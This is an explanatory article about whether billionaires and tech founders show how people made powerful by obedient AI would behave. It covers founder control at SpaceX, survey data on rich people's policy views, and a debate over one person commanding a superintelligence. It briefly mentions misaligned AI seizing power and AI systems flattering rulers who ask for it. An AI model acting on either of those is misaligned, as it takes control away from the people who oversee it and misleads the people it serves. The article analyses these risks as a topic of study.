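# Billionaires and tech founders as evidence about people made powerful by AI

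## Why billionaires and founders are used as a test

Developers can build artificial intelligence (AI) that is autonomous, or AI that enlarges a particular person's abilities. Autonomous AI chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts without waiting for anyone's approval. With the other kind, the person decides what to do and the software supplies the research, engineering and labour. Some people who fear autonomous AI propose that developers work on enlarging human abilities instead. Billionaires and technology founders serve as evidence in this debate because they can already do far more than other people, and their behaviour can be observed.

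The proposal is appealing because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an autonomous system will pursue the goals its makers intended. A person already has human wants, including affection for other people and some capacity for shame. If the AI only carries out what such a person intends, the worry about alien goals seems to go away, leaving a human with much more power. The idea also appears in business plans. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, lists "Launch digital human augmentation" among its growth strategies and includes a warning that such systems depend on unproven technology and may never make money.

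Critics reply that being familiar doesn't make powerful people safe. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues that some of the dynamics that could let misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) seize power could also let the humans who control AI seize it. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Workers can quit, leak, strike or work slowly, so their leaders have to persuade them that the work is good, or at least tolerable. Someone with a large enough AI workforce doesn't have to persuade anyone. On this view, much of the decency that powerful people show may come from their dependence on other people's cooperation, and AI could remove that dependence without improving their character.

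The proposal also depends on an AI workforce obedient enough to carry out a person's intentions, and making it obedient is a large part of the problem the proposal was meant to avoid. The comparison with billionaires is only about what the person would do with a workforce that already obeys.

Rich people are used as the test, rather than presidents, generals or dictators, mainly because public office complicates the evidence. Office comes with legal duties, armies and tax revenue, and people gain it through elections or force. Rich people have a more general kind of power, because they can hire labour, buy information and own technology, and use all of it for whatever they like. One example is SpaceX, which is controlled by a single, unelected shareholder. It operates about 9,600 communications satellites and is the main launch provider for the US government, according to SpaceX's *Prospectus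 for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). It also owns the social network X and so much computing capacity that Anthropic, a rival AI developer, agreed in May 2026 to pay it $1.25 billion a month to use some of it.

*Capability without office* is the power to cause large effects through money, companies or technology while holding no elected or appointed post. A billionaire who accepts a government job does not meet this definition while in that job. An *AI-amplified individual* is a person whose AI systems carry out his or her intentions, so that one person can do what once took a large organisation. The argument from billionaires uses existing people with capability without office to draw conclusions about AI-amplified individuals, most of whom do not exist yet.

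That argument depends on AI amplifying people unevenly. A billionaire is powerful relative to everyone else, so if everybody had the same excellent AI, nobody would be in a billionaire's position, however much each person could do. 80,000 Hours allows that strong commercial competition could put ever smarter models in consumers' hands and even out differences between people. It also notes that companies already use some models without releasing them, and that access to the best systems could become very limited if they grow more dangerous or the market becomes less competitive. The billionaire comparison is about that unequal future, and even there it is a long extrapolation. By 80,000 Hours' figures, no company today earns as much as 1 percent of world output, while the people it worries about would be making all the important decisions about the future.

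### How many people, and how rich

*Billionaire Census 2026*, from the wealth-data company Altrata, counted 3,795 billionaires in 2025, with a combined wealth of $15.1 trillion (Imberg and Shaban, 2026). That is about one person in every two million, and their combined wealth is close to half the size of the US economy (Fortune, 2026). The 400 richest people in the United States, as ranked by Forbes magazine, had a total of $8 trillion in 2026, up $1.4 trillion in a year, and the minimum fortune needed to make the list was $4.4 billion (CultureMap Houston, *Houston oil tycoon is city's richest billionaire for 2026, Forbes finds*, 2026).

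All these figures are rough estimates. Scripps News (2026) reported that Forbes's own world list for 2026 had more than 3,400 people, worth over $20 trillion. So Forbes counted about a tenth fewer billionaires than Altrata but about a third more wealth. The later date may explain some of the extra wealth, but it can hardly explain the lower count. Any ratio based on billionaires' wealth, such as the share they give away, is also uncertain as a result.

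The word "billionaire" also covers very different people. Imberg and Shaban found that 46 percent of billionaires have between $1 billion and $2 billion, and that the median fortune is about $2 billion. The 29 people with more than $50 billion each hold $4.1 trillion altogether, or 27 percent of the group's total wealth. In 2017 only ten people had fortunes that large, and they held 7 percent. Somebody with $2 billion may own a regional property business and have less influence than a mid-ranking cabinet minister. The richest billionaires resemble an AI-amplified individual much more closely, and technology fortunes are also concentrated among them. Seven of the eight richest people on the Forbes list owe their wealth to technology companies, although banking and finance is the most common industry among billionaires as a whole.

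This creates a trade-off between relevance and sample size. The 29 are the best comparison, but they are so few that a few loud personalities can dominate the sample. The 3,795 are numerous enough for statistics, but most of them lack the kind of power at issue. They are also unrepresentative of people in general, with an average age of 71 and only 13 percent women. Just 8 percent inherited their whole fortune. Nearly all the rest made at least part of theirs, and the process of getting rich may have favoured certain characters.

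### Founder control

A large shareholder ordinarily cannot run a company at will, because other shareholders vote too. Many technology founders have more power because of *founder control*, which is voting power that exceeds a founder's share of ownership, usually through a special class of shares. In a February report on SpaceX's plans, Fortune (2026) named Meta and Google's parent Alphabet among the US technology firms with two classes of shares. It described the usual pattern as 10 or even 20 votes a share for founders and insiders and one vote a share for everybody else. Companies tend to argue that this lets founders pursue a longer-term vision, while critics object that it makes founders less accountable.

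Suppose a founder owns a fraction *f* of a company's shares, all with ten votes each, and outsiders own the rest with one vote each. The founder holds 10*f* / (1 + 9*f*) of the votes, which is a majority when *f* exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. The founder could therefore sell nine tenths of the company and still win every vote decided by simple majority. With 20 votes a share, the threshold drops below 5 percent.

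Musk's control of SpaceX is more secure. The company's Class B shares carry ten votes each and its Class A shares carry one. In its US filing of June 3, 2026, SpaceX expected him to hold about 849 million Class A and 5.2 billion Class B shares after the public offering, giving him about 82.4 percent of the votes. Those share counts imply that he would own around 46 percent of the company. The European prospectus, published two days later, gave 83.6 percent of the votes, which would put his ownership nearer 50 percent. About 1.3 billion of the Class B shares are restricted. He fully earns them only if he meets performance and other conditions, but he can vote them in the meantime.

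Only holders of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he owns nearly 92 percent of those shares. He therefore cannot be removed without his own vote, as Fortune (2026) reported in May, citing a letter from overseers of investment funds who objected to the structure. SpaceX also counts as a "controlled company" under stock-exchange rules, so it does not need a majority of independent directors, though its audit committee must be fully independent.

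Musk still faces some restraints. SpaceX warned investors in the same US filing that its rockets need launch licences from the Federal Aviation Administration and that its satellites need permission from the Federal Communications Commission to use radio spectrum. Founder control removes the power of investors and directors to overrule or dismiss the founder, but it doesn't remove the state's checks. Founders are therefore more informative than most rich people about how someone behaves once one familiar check is gone, but they are limited evidence about a person who has escaped the others too.

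### Three explanations for the same conduct

The conduct of billionaires and founders has several causes, which carry over to people made powerful by AI in different ways. Counting the frauds they committed and the hospitals they funded is therefore not enough to show whether great power makes people bad or leaves them much as they were. *Selection* is the process by which people with certain traits are more likely to become rich or powerful. The *effect of wealth* is the change that becoming rich causes in a person. An *external constraint* is anything outside a person that limits what they can do, such as law, voters, markets, employees and investors.

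An invented example shows how people's willingness to cheat can be confused with how often they are stopped. In it, researchers follow 1,000 founders and 1,000 ordinary managers for ten years and count how many in each group seriously deceive investors or regulators. They find 20 managers and 60 founders who do. For simplicity, the rate of misconduct is *w* × (1 − *s*), where *w* is the share of people willing to cheat and *s* is the share of those willing people who are stopped. Among the managers, 10 percent are willing and outside checks stop 80 percent of those, leaving 2 percent, or 20 people.

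Any of three causes could produce the founders' 60. The first is selection. Competition to build a company may favour unscrupulous people, so that 30 percent of founders were willing to cheat from the start and the usual checks stop 80 percent of them. The second is the effect of wealth. Founders may have begun like everyone else, with 10 percent willing to cheat, until getting rich raised the figure to 30 percent, with the usual checks again stopping 80 percent of them. The third is a difference in external constraint. Founders may be as honest as the managers and remain so, but have compliant boards and expensive lawyers, so that only 40 percent of would-be cheats are stopped. A researcher with only the final count cannot tell which cause produced it.

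The stories lead to different predictions once people start to gain power from AI. The table gives the number of cheats per 1,000 people made powerful by AI in each story, assuming that this power changes people the way wealth does.

| What explains the founders' 60 | AI power goes to people drawn by lottery, under the checks founders face now | AI power goes to people drawn by lottery, with no checks | AI power goes to today's founders, with no checks |
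|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 20 | 100 | 300 |
| Effect of wealth | 60 | 300 | 300 |
| External constraint | 60 | 100 | 100 |

If selection explains the misconduct, the main concern is who gets the AI. Misconduct would fall back to the ordinary level if the AI were given out by lottery, but the race to control the best systems looks more like a contest that the most ambitious competitors win. If wealth itself corrupts people, choosing decent people at the outset gives little protection, and the sensible precaution is to limit how much power anybody gets or how long they keep it. If weak constraint is the explanation, founders' characters matter less than what currently gets in their way. One current constraint is that employees can refuse to go along, and an AI workforce would remove it.

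The real answer is presumably some mixture, and the numbers here are made up. But whatever the numbers, the observed rate of misconduct can't exceed the share of people who are willing to commit it. Removing checks can therefore only leave misconduct where it is or make it worse, unless, as some argue, having nothing to fear makes people kinder. This makes good behaviour as hard to interpret as bad. Suppose that only 2 percent of billionaires ever did anything terrible. That could mean that 2 percent are willing and nothing stops them, or that half are willing and checks stop 96 percent of those. Without checks, the rate would stay at 2 percent in the first case and rise to 50 percent in the second.

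The number of people also matters, because a low average risk is less reassuring when each person can do a great deal of harm. If 29 people, the number with fortunes above $50 billion, each had an independent 2 percent chance of serious misconduct, the chance that at least one would commit it would be about 44 percent. At 6 percent each, it would be about 83 percent.

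## Three readings of the same people

People draw three different conclusions about people made powerful by AI from the same billionaires and founders. Some see the rich as a warning, because great wealth seems to let people serve themselves and avoid being corrected. Others are fairly reassured, because they think most people, including the rich, wish others more good than harm and would help more if helping required less sacrifice. Still others think today's rich are weak evidence either way, because nobody alive has had the kind of power that AI might give.

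Many of the arguments come from a 2026 debate about a case more extreme than any billionaire, in which one person or a handful of people command an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (Herd, 2026) presents the optimistic side at full length. Seth Herd and an opponent who held the warning exchanged drafts privately, revised them in response to each other for about ten rounds over a month, and published while still disagreeing. Both would prefer that nobody build such an AI, or that it follow human morality instead of one person's orders. They disagreed about how a person would behave with it, and about whether many people with powerful AI would be safer than one.

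### The rich as a warning

Nobody has to think rich people are unusually cruel to take them as a warning. It is enough to think they are ordinary. The argument goes like this:

1. People spend most of what they have on themselves, their families and their friends.
2. When their own interests conflict with those of strangers, their own usually win.
3. They treat strangers decently largely because they need the strangers' cooperation or fear the consequences of mistreating them.
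4. Great wealth weakens both the need and the fear, and AI could weaken them much further.

The conclusion is that a person with vastly more power would mostly serve himself, at other people's expense whenever that was convenient.

Household budgets are the simplest evidence that people mostly look after themselves and their families. An AI that does what its owner wants has much the same effect as a large rise in the owner's income, and there is a long record of how people use higher incomes. People in rich countries are many times wealthier than their ancestors, yet gifts and charity made up only about 3 percent of a typical American household's spending in 2019.

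When interests conflict, people can cause harm without malice. Many privately admit that they dislike animal suffering but eat meat anyway, because giving it up would be a sacrifice. Similarly, if AIs that can suffer were more productive than AIs that can't, owners who bore them no ill will might still use them. A developer could in principle sell an AI that works for everyone's good, but buyers will presumably want one that works for them, just as employers want workers who do. Training the AI to obey the law wouldn't add much kindness either, since selfish people already obey the law for fear of punishment, and the law allows a great deal, including factory farms.

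Herd's opponent argued from history that the size of the power gap matters more than the ruler's other circumstances. The same King Leopold II was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese. The early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour, but that did nothing to protect them. So a ruler with powerful AI might still treat people badly, even without needing to exploit anybody's labour.

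Even a well-meaning ruler could do harm by forcing a religion or an ideology on people who couldn't refuse. A wise AI adviser might talk him out of it, but the opponent doubted that rulers would tolerate one. They have always liked yes-men, and he pointed out that the US government had just demanded that Anthropic's AI place no restrictions on it. An AI that agreed with everything could let a ruler drift until other people seemed less important or less real to him.

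The warning from today's rich is mostly about accountability. Paul Krugman, in *Democracy in an Age of Powermaxxing*, argues that the very rich played little direct part in campaign finance as recently as the 2000s but now buy political influence on a large scale. Musk's control of SpaceX raises the same concern within a company. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that as AI replaces workers, the interests of the powerful will diverge from everyone else's just as their power becomes more entrenched.

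The people who end up with the most AI may also be unrepresentative of people in general. Tom Davidson makes this point in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He expects anyone willing to seize the world with AI to have more of the "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy) than is usual. But he is writing about would-be dictators, and building a company selects for these traits much less strongly than staging a coup does.

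### The rich as a reassurance

The optimistic case begins with the idea that people help more when helping costs them less. Suppose a person values a benefit to a stranger at some fraction *a* of an equal benefit to himself. He will help when *a* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *b* is the size of the benefit and *c* is what it costs him. If *a* is one thousandth, he won't spend $100 to do a stranger $10,000 worth of good, because that good is worth only $10 to him. If AI cut the cost to one cent, he would help, even though he would care no more about strangers than before.

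Herd relies heavily on this. He thinks that when helping others takes almost no sacrifice, people need only slightly more empathy than sadism to produce a good future. But the sign of *a* matters a great deal, because a person with a negative *a* wants strangers to suffer and could also bring that about with little sacrifice.

Giving away a small share of a very large fortune could do a lot of good, even if getting richer never led people to give a larger share. Based on Altrata's estimate of billionaires' wealth, 1 percent of it would come to about $18 for each person alive. If AI multiplied those fortunes by ten thousand (an invented figure), the same 1 percent would come to about $180,000 each, which could be enough for everybody to live well.

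Scott Alexander (2026), in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, takes this argument to an extreme. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has pledged to give a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate. Alexander therefore tells anxious readers that even if a few oligarchs end up owning the galaxies, the worst case for everyone else is "owning a terraformed moon in one of [Amodei's] galaxies". The essay is playful, and one man's pledge is weak evidence. Alexander is more guarded in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He suggests there that a tiny amount of redistribution plus private charity might make even the poor very rich, but also that cheap AI labour would remove a major pressure on countries to serve their citizens.

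Herd's opponent rejects the whole line of argument. Powerful people want to be charitable to some degree, he says, but they also want to lord it over others, and with enough power they would do both. Some people would live in the pleasant places that charity provides, and many others in places run by someone less nice. Herd subtracts the bad motive from the good one, while his opponent expects the two motives to affect different people. If the opponent is right, a ruler could be kind on balance and still do terrible things to anyone he had a grudge against.

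#### The secure-power thesis

Herd also thinks that power can improve people. The *secure-power thesis* is his claim that power which its holder cannot lose makes most people better, because competition and fear are what corrupt. He gets there in steps:

1. Most people are "basically good", which he defines as wishing others more good than ill. He includes even most people whom psychologists would class as psychopaths.
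2. How people behave, and in time what their character becomes, depends largely on the circumstances they think they are in. Competition and threat make them worse.
3. No ruler has ever been secure. Most monarchs risked death and torture, for themselves and those they loved, if they lost their grip on power.
4. A loyal superintelligence with no rivals would end that danger. It would also make generosity almost free and give the ruler honest, expert advice.
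5. The ruler would therefore behave better, and over decades or centuries of safety would become a better person.

On this account, "power corrupts" describes a real pattern in history but is wrong about the cause. Herd's example is late serfdom in Russia. Nobles exploited their serfs for money, and some of the worst abuses seem to have come when a noble faced ruin and had to extract more. Sadism appears to have been rare. Herd says that everything he knows about the period comes from asking two AI models, so the example is more useful as an illustration of his thesis than as evidence for it.

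In other cases he blames ignorance. A Soviet regional party chief assured Nikita Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled output for years. A ruler with an honest superintelligence would not fall for such a promise.

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson partly agrees. He accepts that people with dark traits often behave badly because it gets them something, and that someone who already leads a world of material abundance has less to gain by mistreating others. He still leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover, partly because humans can be vengeful or sadistic.

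Herd estimates a 90 to 99 percent chance of good to very good results if one person gained control of a superintelligence and kept it for as long as they wanted. For the people most likely to gain control, he puts the chance of a truly horrible result at 1 to 10 percent. This is the case where the person is extremely sadistic or has no empathy at all. He says he is very uncertain, and he has no data to support the numbers.

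He also concedes that the powerful start out with somewhat worse temperaments than average. Viciousness often helps people gain power, he says, but so can a reputation for being trustworthy and cooperative. Elsewhere in the debate he guessed that people who are sadistic towards most others make up less than 1 percent of humanity. If as many as 10 percent of the likeliest rulers are like that, competition for power has made such people at least ten times as common among them as in humanity as a whole. The typical powerful person could still be only a little worse than anyone else, but that is not very reassuring if a single bad ruler could hold power permanently.

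The thesis is reassuring only about one ruler without rivals, or a small group that cooperates. Herd considers several billionaires with competing AIs much riskier, since rivals may feel driven to drastic action. His opponent agrees that rivalry is dangerous. He argues that helping ordinary people makes an overlord less effective at competing, so he expects the overlords who care least about them to win.

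From there the two reach opposite conclusions. Herd would prefer to have one person in charge. He argues that if most people had AI that could invent new weapons, defenders would need a defence against every weapon it invented. He compares such an AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. In his view, only near-total surveillance could prevent disaster, and whoever ran it would hold the concentrated power that spreading AI was meant to avoid. His opponent would spread AI widely, arguing that the world's defences improve along with its weapons. For example, one person's AI could cure a virus that somebody else made in a basement. He adds that famines killed many millions in India under British rule and stopped once Indians governed themselves.

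There are many billionaires and they compete with each other, so their situation is closer to the one both debaters fear than to the one Herd is hopeful about. If AI first makes a few dozen rival founders more powerful, Herd's optimism doesn't apply to them until one has won.

#### Doing what nobody else will

Other optimists care less about rich people's kindness than about what they get done. Governments and large organisations act only when enough people agree, and some valuable projects never win that agreement. A very rich person can go ahead without it. Technology billionaires have started space programmes and paid for research into greatly extending human life. Some admirers think organised society would never have got around to either. On this view, more of these neglected projects would happen if more individuals had great capabilities.

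In this argument, the billionaire is useful because he needs nobody's permission. That freedom also worries people who take the rich as a warning, a drawback the argument's supporters don't always mention. Whether the freedom is worth having depends on how often rich people's unusual judgements are right, and on who is harmed when they are wrong.

### Objections to the secure-power thesis

Herd argued that the powerful mostly hurt people for practical reasons and seldom out of sadism. A commenter, who summed up the essay as "the real dictatorship has never been tried", didn't see why that should count in favour of the powerful. The commenter argued that almost everyone has daily chances to rob someone weaker, and a good person doesn't take them. If rulers tortured people for profit, they were willing to do enormous harm for a small gain, which the commenter thought was what being evil ordinarily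 means.

Herd replied that profit would no longer matter once a ruler's AI could outproduce everyone else. He also repeated that even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism, and that this is enough for a good future on average. This is a reasonable answer about cruelty for money, but it is less convincing about things that only other people can supply, such as sex, deference and admiration, because no amount of production makes those plentiful. Herd thinks any ruler who wasn't highly sadistic would prefer sexual partners who liked and respected him.

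Another reader pointed out that many people are already more or less safe and still worry about what others think of them. A dictator might want to shape everybody's culture and opinions so that they keep thinking well of him. Herd called this a good point, but answered that social anxiety is far milder than the fear that a usurper will torture your family, and that the most straightforward way to be liked is to give people what they want. He admitted that horrible people do win status with some crowds. He also said that a ruler could have the AI make everyone think highly of him, and that this need not be very harmful in itself. Many people would surely regard it as a catastrophe. The conduct of people who are already secure is an obvious place to look for evidence.

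One reader objected at more length that comfort makes people complacent. People often make moral progress because something in their lives feels wrong, and a ruler who could have any pleasure on request would have little reason to change. The reader took Herd to be assuming that the ruler has a small, constant chance each day of asking the AI to help him grow wiser, so that with enough days he would almost certainly ask. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, the probability that he still hadn't asked after a century would be about 2.6 percent.

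But the ruler might first ask for something else, such as a change to his own mind that left him with no wish to grow. If on any given day he is nine times as likely to make that request as the wise one, he has only about a one in ten chance of making the wise request first, however long he lives. Unlimited time guarantees a good ending only if he can't do anything irreversible before then.

The same reader imagined an overlord who is three years old. The child gets whatever he asks for, and he faces difficulties or matures intellectually only if he asks to. He probably wouldn't grow into even a fairly good version of himself. The reader was similarly unsure that an adult with unlimited power would end up anywhere sensible.

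Herd answered that nobody has to change. In his view, most people have more goodwill than ill will, so a ruler with average values need only tell the AI to make life better for people, in as much or as little detail as he likes. That keeps the optimistic conclusion but gives up the most original part of the argument. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he had written that the long-term outcome would probably depend more on decades or centuries of secure reflection than on the ruler's starting values. If starting values are good enough, the case depends on the ruler wishing others well from the beginning and having to give up little to be generous. Otherwise, Herd still needs a reason to expect the reflection to happen.

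Herd's reasons are that the ruler would hear people call him a tyrant and a child, and would almost certainly ask his AI whether they had a point. Herd expects a superintelligence to flatter only on request, and thinks a ruler who had asked for flattery would remember asking. Yet in a footnote he accepts that leaders tend to collect sycophants and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that the same habit will lead them to tell the AI to flatter them, which is much the same prediction his opponent had made.

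One commenter suggested that a simpler way to find the crux was to ask both men whether they supported any kind of wealth tax. He was fairly sure that Herd's opponent would, and guessed, less confidently, that Herd would oppose one or want one too small to matter. In fact, Herd strongly favours some sort of wealth tax during the transition to advanced AI, at least until somebody has properly analysed the alternatives. He didn't think it had much to do with his argument, which is about a later world of abundance.

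His opponent thinks the tax is relevant. If people were good enough by nature, he says, there wouldn't be so much easily preventable homelessness today. He also doubts that the world of abundance will arrive, because competition can use up any amount of resources, and anyone who refuses to spend them on competing gets taken over. Herd expects the period of intense competition to be fairly brief. Even if it weren't, he argues, spending 1 percent of a rapidly growing economy on giving people what they want would leave them better off than ever. The two agree about the tax but disagree about whether the powerful will ever stop competing.

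### The rich as weak evidence

The behaviour of billionaires may not support either conclusion. Today's rich compete with one another, depend on employees, customers and governments, and will die. A person amplified by AI might have no serious competitors, need nobody's labour and live far longer. If competition, dependence and mortality strongly shape how people behave, then billionaires are a poor guide to how such a person would behave.

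Evidence is weak in this sense when both hypotheses predict it almost equally well. Suppose an observer thinks amplified people are as likely to be dangerous as safe. After studying how billionaires behave, she decides that the chance of seeing such a record would be 60 percent if amplified people were dangerous and 50 percent if they were safe. Her estimate of the probability that they are dangerous should rise from 50 percent to about 55 percent. If the two figures had been 90 and 10, it should have risen to 90 percent. A long list of scandals or donations may therefore change a careful person's estimate very little.

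Herd uses this point himself. A ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't need to take other people's resources and wouldn't be ignorant or incompetent, so how he treated his subjects would depend entirely on what he wanted. Since no leader has ever had one, Herd calls historical leaders "only tangential evidence". So one can, like Herd, be optimistic about amplified people and still think the record of powerful people proves little.

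That combination limits the evidence Herd can use for his own view. He mentions that the powerful usually care for pets and children and attempt charitable works. But if we discount their cruelty because they were under pressure, we should also discount their kindness, because they had allies to keep and reputations to protect. That leaves him with evidence from psychology. He thinks research on how circumstances shape people supports him, though only indirectly, and he observes that happy and fulfilled people almost never seem to abuse those in their power.

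His opponent thinks history is more useful than that. He argues that large power imbalances are nothing new, and that the past sets an upper limit on how good people can be by nature. This follows if people's willingness to do harm stays fixed. The secure-power thesis is that this willingness falls, so Herd has no reason to accept the limit. Neither man can settle this by adding more examples of rulers who had something to fear.

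Herd's opponent blames the horrors in the Congo on Leopold's power over people who could not hold him to account, while Herd blames the rubber trade. Comparing Leopold's conduct there with his conduct in Belgium can't separate the two causes, because in the Congo he had both the power and the profits. The treatment of Native Americans has the same problem, because the settlers had overwhelming strength and also wanted the land.

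Billionaires are a poor guide to an immortal ruler with no rivals, but a better guide to the earlier period in which AI might greatly enlarge what some people can do while they still have competitors, investors and governments to deal with. That period matters because what happens then may determine who, if anyone, ends up without rivals.

### Where the readings part

The three readings lead people to expect different things, or to draw different lessons from the same thing, on six points.

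- Aims. If the very rich want roughly what other people want, optimists can say that amplified people would too. That would not refute the warning, which assumes only ordinary selfishness. An unusual appetite for dominance among the rich would hurt the optimists more.
- Giving. Optimists need rich people to give something to strangers when it costs them little. Whether the share rises as they get richer matters less to them than how much there is to share. People who take the rich as a warning look at how much goes unspent and who chooses the causes, and sceptics note that reputation may explain some of the gifts.
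- Influence. Rich people who seek political power and usually get their way are evidence that money escapes accountability. Frequent defeats would be evidence of working constraints, and would leave open what the same people would do if they always won.
- Risk. A kind person who accepts long odds can still do immense damage. If founders gamble more readily than others, particularly with other people's lives and money, then goodwill is not enough to make an amplified person safe.
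- Change over time. The secure-power thesis fits people who become kinder as they become safer. It fits badly with people who stay just as competitive, or care less about others, after they have nothing material left to fear. A sceptic would add that no fortune protects its owner from everything.
- Constraint. If law, employees and rivals account for most of the decent behaviour of the rich, losing those checks would be dangerous. If the pressure of rivals accounts for most of the bad behaviour, removing that pressure could help. AI might take away both at once, and the two sides disagree about which loss would matter more.

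## Whether the very rich want what other people want

The optimistic case depends on the very rich wanting fairly ordinary things. Researchers have tested a small part of this by asking rich Americans about taxes, public spending, regulation and trade. Their answers differ from other people's, much more on some issues than on others. Technology founders also answer quite differently from the rest of the rich.

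Views on government policy cover only a fraction of what someone might want from an obedient AI workforce. They are still informative, because views on taxes or labour law are partly views on what strangers should get and who should be able to overrule whom. A bigger problem is that the people who answered these surveys were mostly millionaires, and few, if any, were billionaires.

### Wealthy households in Chicago

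*Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (Page, Bartels and Seawright, 2013) reports interviews from 2011 with wealthy households in the Chicago area. The interviews were meant to cover roughly the richest 1 percent of Americans, and the respondents had a mean wealth of about $14 million. Seventeen percent thought the government should redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with a little over half of the public. The respondents were also much more conservative than the public on economic regulation, and especially on social welfare programmes.

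Most of the disagreement seems to be about economics. Earlier research found that the top fifth of Americans by income, a much broader group, were more conservative than other people on economic questions but more liberal on social ones.

The study was a pilot in one city, with no more than about a hundred respondents. A sample of 100 gives the 17 percent figure a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so chance can't explain a gap of 35 points or so. Chance could more easily explain the signs Page and colleagues found that people with $40 million or more, the top tenth of 1 percent, were more conservative still. That subgroup must have been small, and even 20 people would give a margin of error of more than 20 points on an evenly split question. If the pattern continued upwards, billionaires would be further from the public than anyone in the study, but that means extending the trend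 a long way, since a fortune of $50 billion is about 3,600 times the average in this sample.

### Technology founders

Founders gave very different answers about taxes. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed them in the last week of February 2017, using Crunchbase, a database of people in the technology industry. They ran small exploratory surveys first, wrote down their predictions, and then contacted a separate group of 4,245 founders and chief executives to test them. They got 691 replies, a response rate of 16 percent, and kept the 603 from people in the United States. The typical respondent was a millionaire who had run a company with about 100 employees.

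Founders of companies that had shut down were less likely to reply, probably because their old email addresses no longer worked. This survivorship bias would be serious in a study of whether starting a company is a good idea, but it matters less here because the founders who succeeded are the ones with unusual power.

Three quarters of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9 percent had supported Donald Trump. Some 83 percent favoured higher taxes on people making over $1 million a year, and 82 percent favoured universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. Forty-four percent agreed that trade policy should put the well-being of people abroad ahead of that of Americans, a higher share than in any other group.

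On regulation, though, they resembled Republican donors. Eighty-two percent said it was too hard to fire workers and that the government should make it easier. Seventy-four percent wanted unions to have less influence, compared with 18 percent of Democratic donors.

In the same week, Broockman and colleagues surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public. They asked everyone to choose among four positions, each combining a view on taxing the wealthy with a view on regulating business. The table shows the totals.

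| Group | Tax the wealthy to fund social programmes | Do not tightly regulate business | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 78% | 79% | 60% |
| Democratic donors | 97% | 36% | 35% |
| Republican donors | 24% | 96% | 21% |
| Democrats in the public | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Republicans in the public | 63% | 62% | 35% |
| Millionaires in the public | 62% | 59% | 30% |

The last row rests on only about 70 people. Even so, founders clearly don't share the usual politics of the rich, and few are libertarians either. Only 24 percent said they would like to live in a society where the government provided nothing but defence and police, compared with 44 percent of ordinary Democrats.

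#### Values or self-interest

Broockman and colleagues tested the cynical explanation that founders are liberal until a policy threatens their companies. They asked a random half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to charge more when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. If founders were only defending their own industry, they should have been much more likely to approve of Uber's pricing than the florists'. But 93 percent of founders thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96 percent thought the florists' was. Among the public, 61 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans called the florists' pricing unfair.

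Another experiment supported the same conclusion. The researchers asked whether government regulation of business does more harm than good, and for some respondents they replaced "business" with "the technology industry". The change made founders about 0.3 points more hostile to regulation on a four-point scale, but it moved Democratic donors, who mostly had no stake in the matter, by nearly 0.5 points. Founders were also about as keen to weaken public-sector unions as private-sector ones, even though their companies never deal with public-sector unions.

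This is good evidence that founders sincerely believe in markets, but it doesn't quite rule out self-interest, because florists are business owners too. The belief that owners should be free to set prices and fire people is convenient for anyone who owns a business, and people can sincerely hold convenient beliefs. Stanford computer science students, most of whom had no companies yet, gave similar answers. About 57 percent of them chose low regulation with redistribution, compared with 39 percent of biology students. So at least some of the outlook seems to come before the money, although other research that Malhotra co-wrote suggests that running a small business also turns people against regulation.

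In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, Ferenstein argued against the cynical reading. He thinks optimism about the future ties the founders' views together. When he and his co-authors asked founders to choose between economic growth and policies that ensure equality but slow growth, 80 percent chose growth. He says they care more about raising everybody's living standards than about closing gaps, and they think a more productive society will have more to give away. This is close to the argument that a tiny share of an AI-driven economy could make everyone rich. So a founder made powerful by AI might well agree with the optimists about what to do and still see nothing wrong with owning almost everything.

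### Dividing other people's money

Telling a researcher that you favour higher taxes doesn't affect your own finances. In *Why do the rich oppose redistribution?*, Cohn, Jessen and colleagues (2019) had people make decisions about real money instead. They recruited 465 Americans from the top 5 percent, defined as having a household income above $250,000 or at least $1 million in financial assets, and 417 from the other 95 percent.

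The researchers then hired online workers, put them in pairs to do the same task, and paid the two members of each pair unequally. Each survey respondent could move money from the better-paid worker to the worse-paid one. The respondents' own pay didn't depend on what they chose, so greed can't explain the results. Each respondent also learned why the pay was unequal, which varied at random:

- In the merit version, the worker who performed better earned more.
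- In the luck version, chance alone decided.
- In the mixed version, performance decided, but each worker ran a 20 percent risk of having his or her performance marked down.

The rich moved less money to the worse-paid worker than other people did. The gap between the groups was largest when pay depended on luck and fairly small when it depended on merit, in which case neither group redistributed much. Similar shares of both groups thought unequal pay was fair if it came from unequal effort, but a larger share of the rich thought it was fair even if it came from luck.

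*Wealthy Americans and redistribution* (Cohn, Jessen and colleagues, 2023) found that people born into wealthy households accepted about as much inequality as the average American, while those who became wealthy later accepted more. In a University of Michigan account, Cohn said that this contradicts the idea that people who started with little will sympathise with those who still have little. If the pattern holds among billionaires, most of them accept more inequality than the average American does, since few simply inherited their fortunes.

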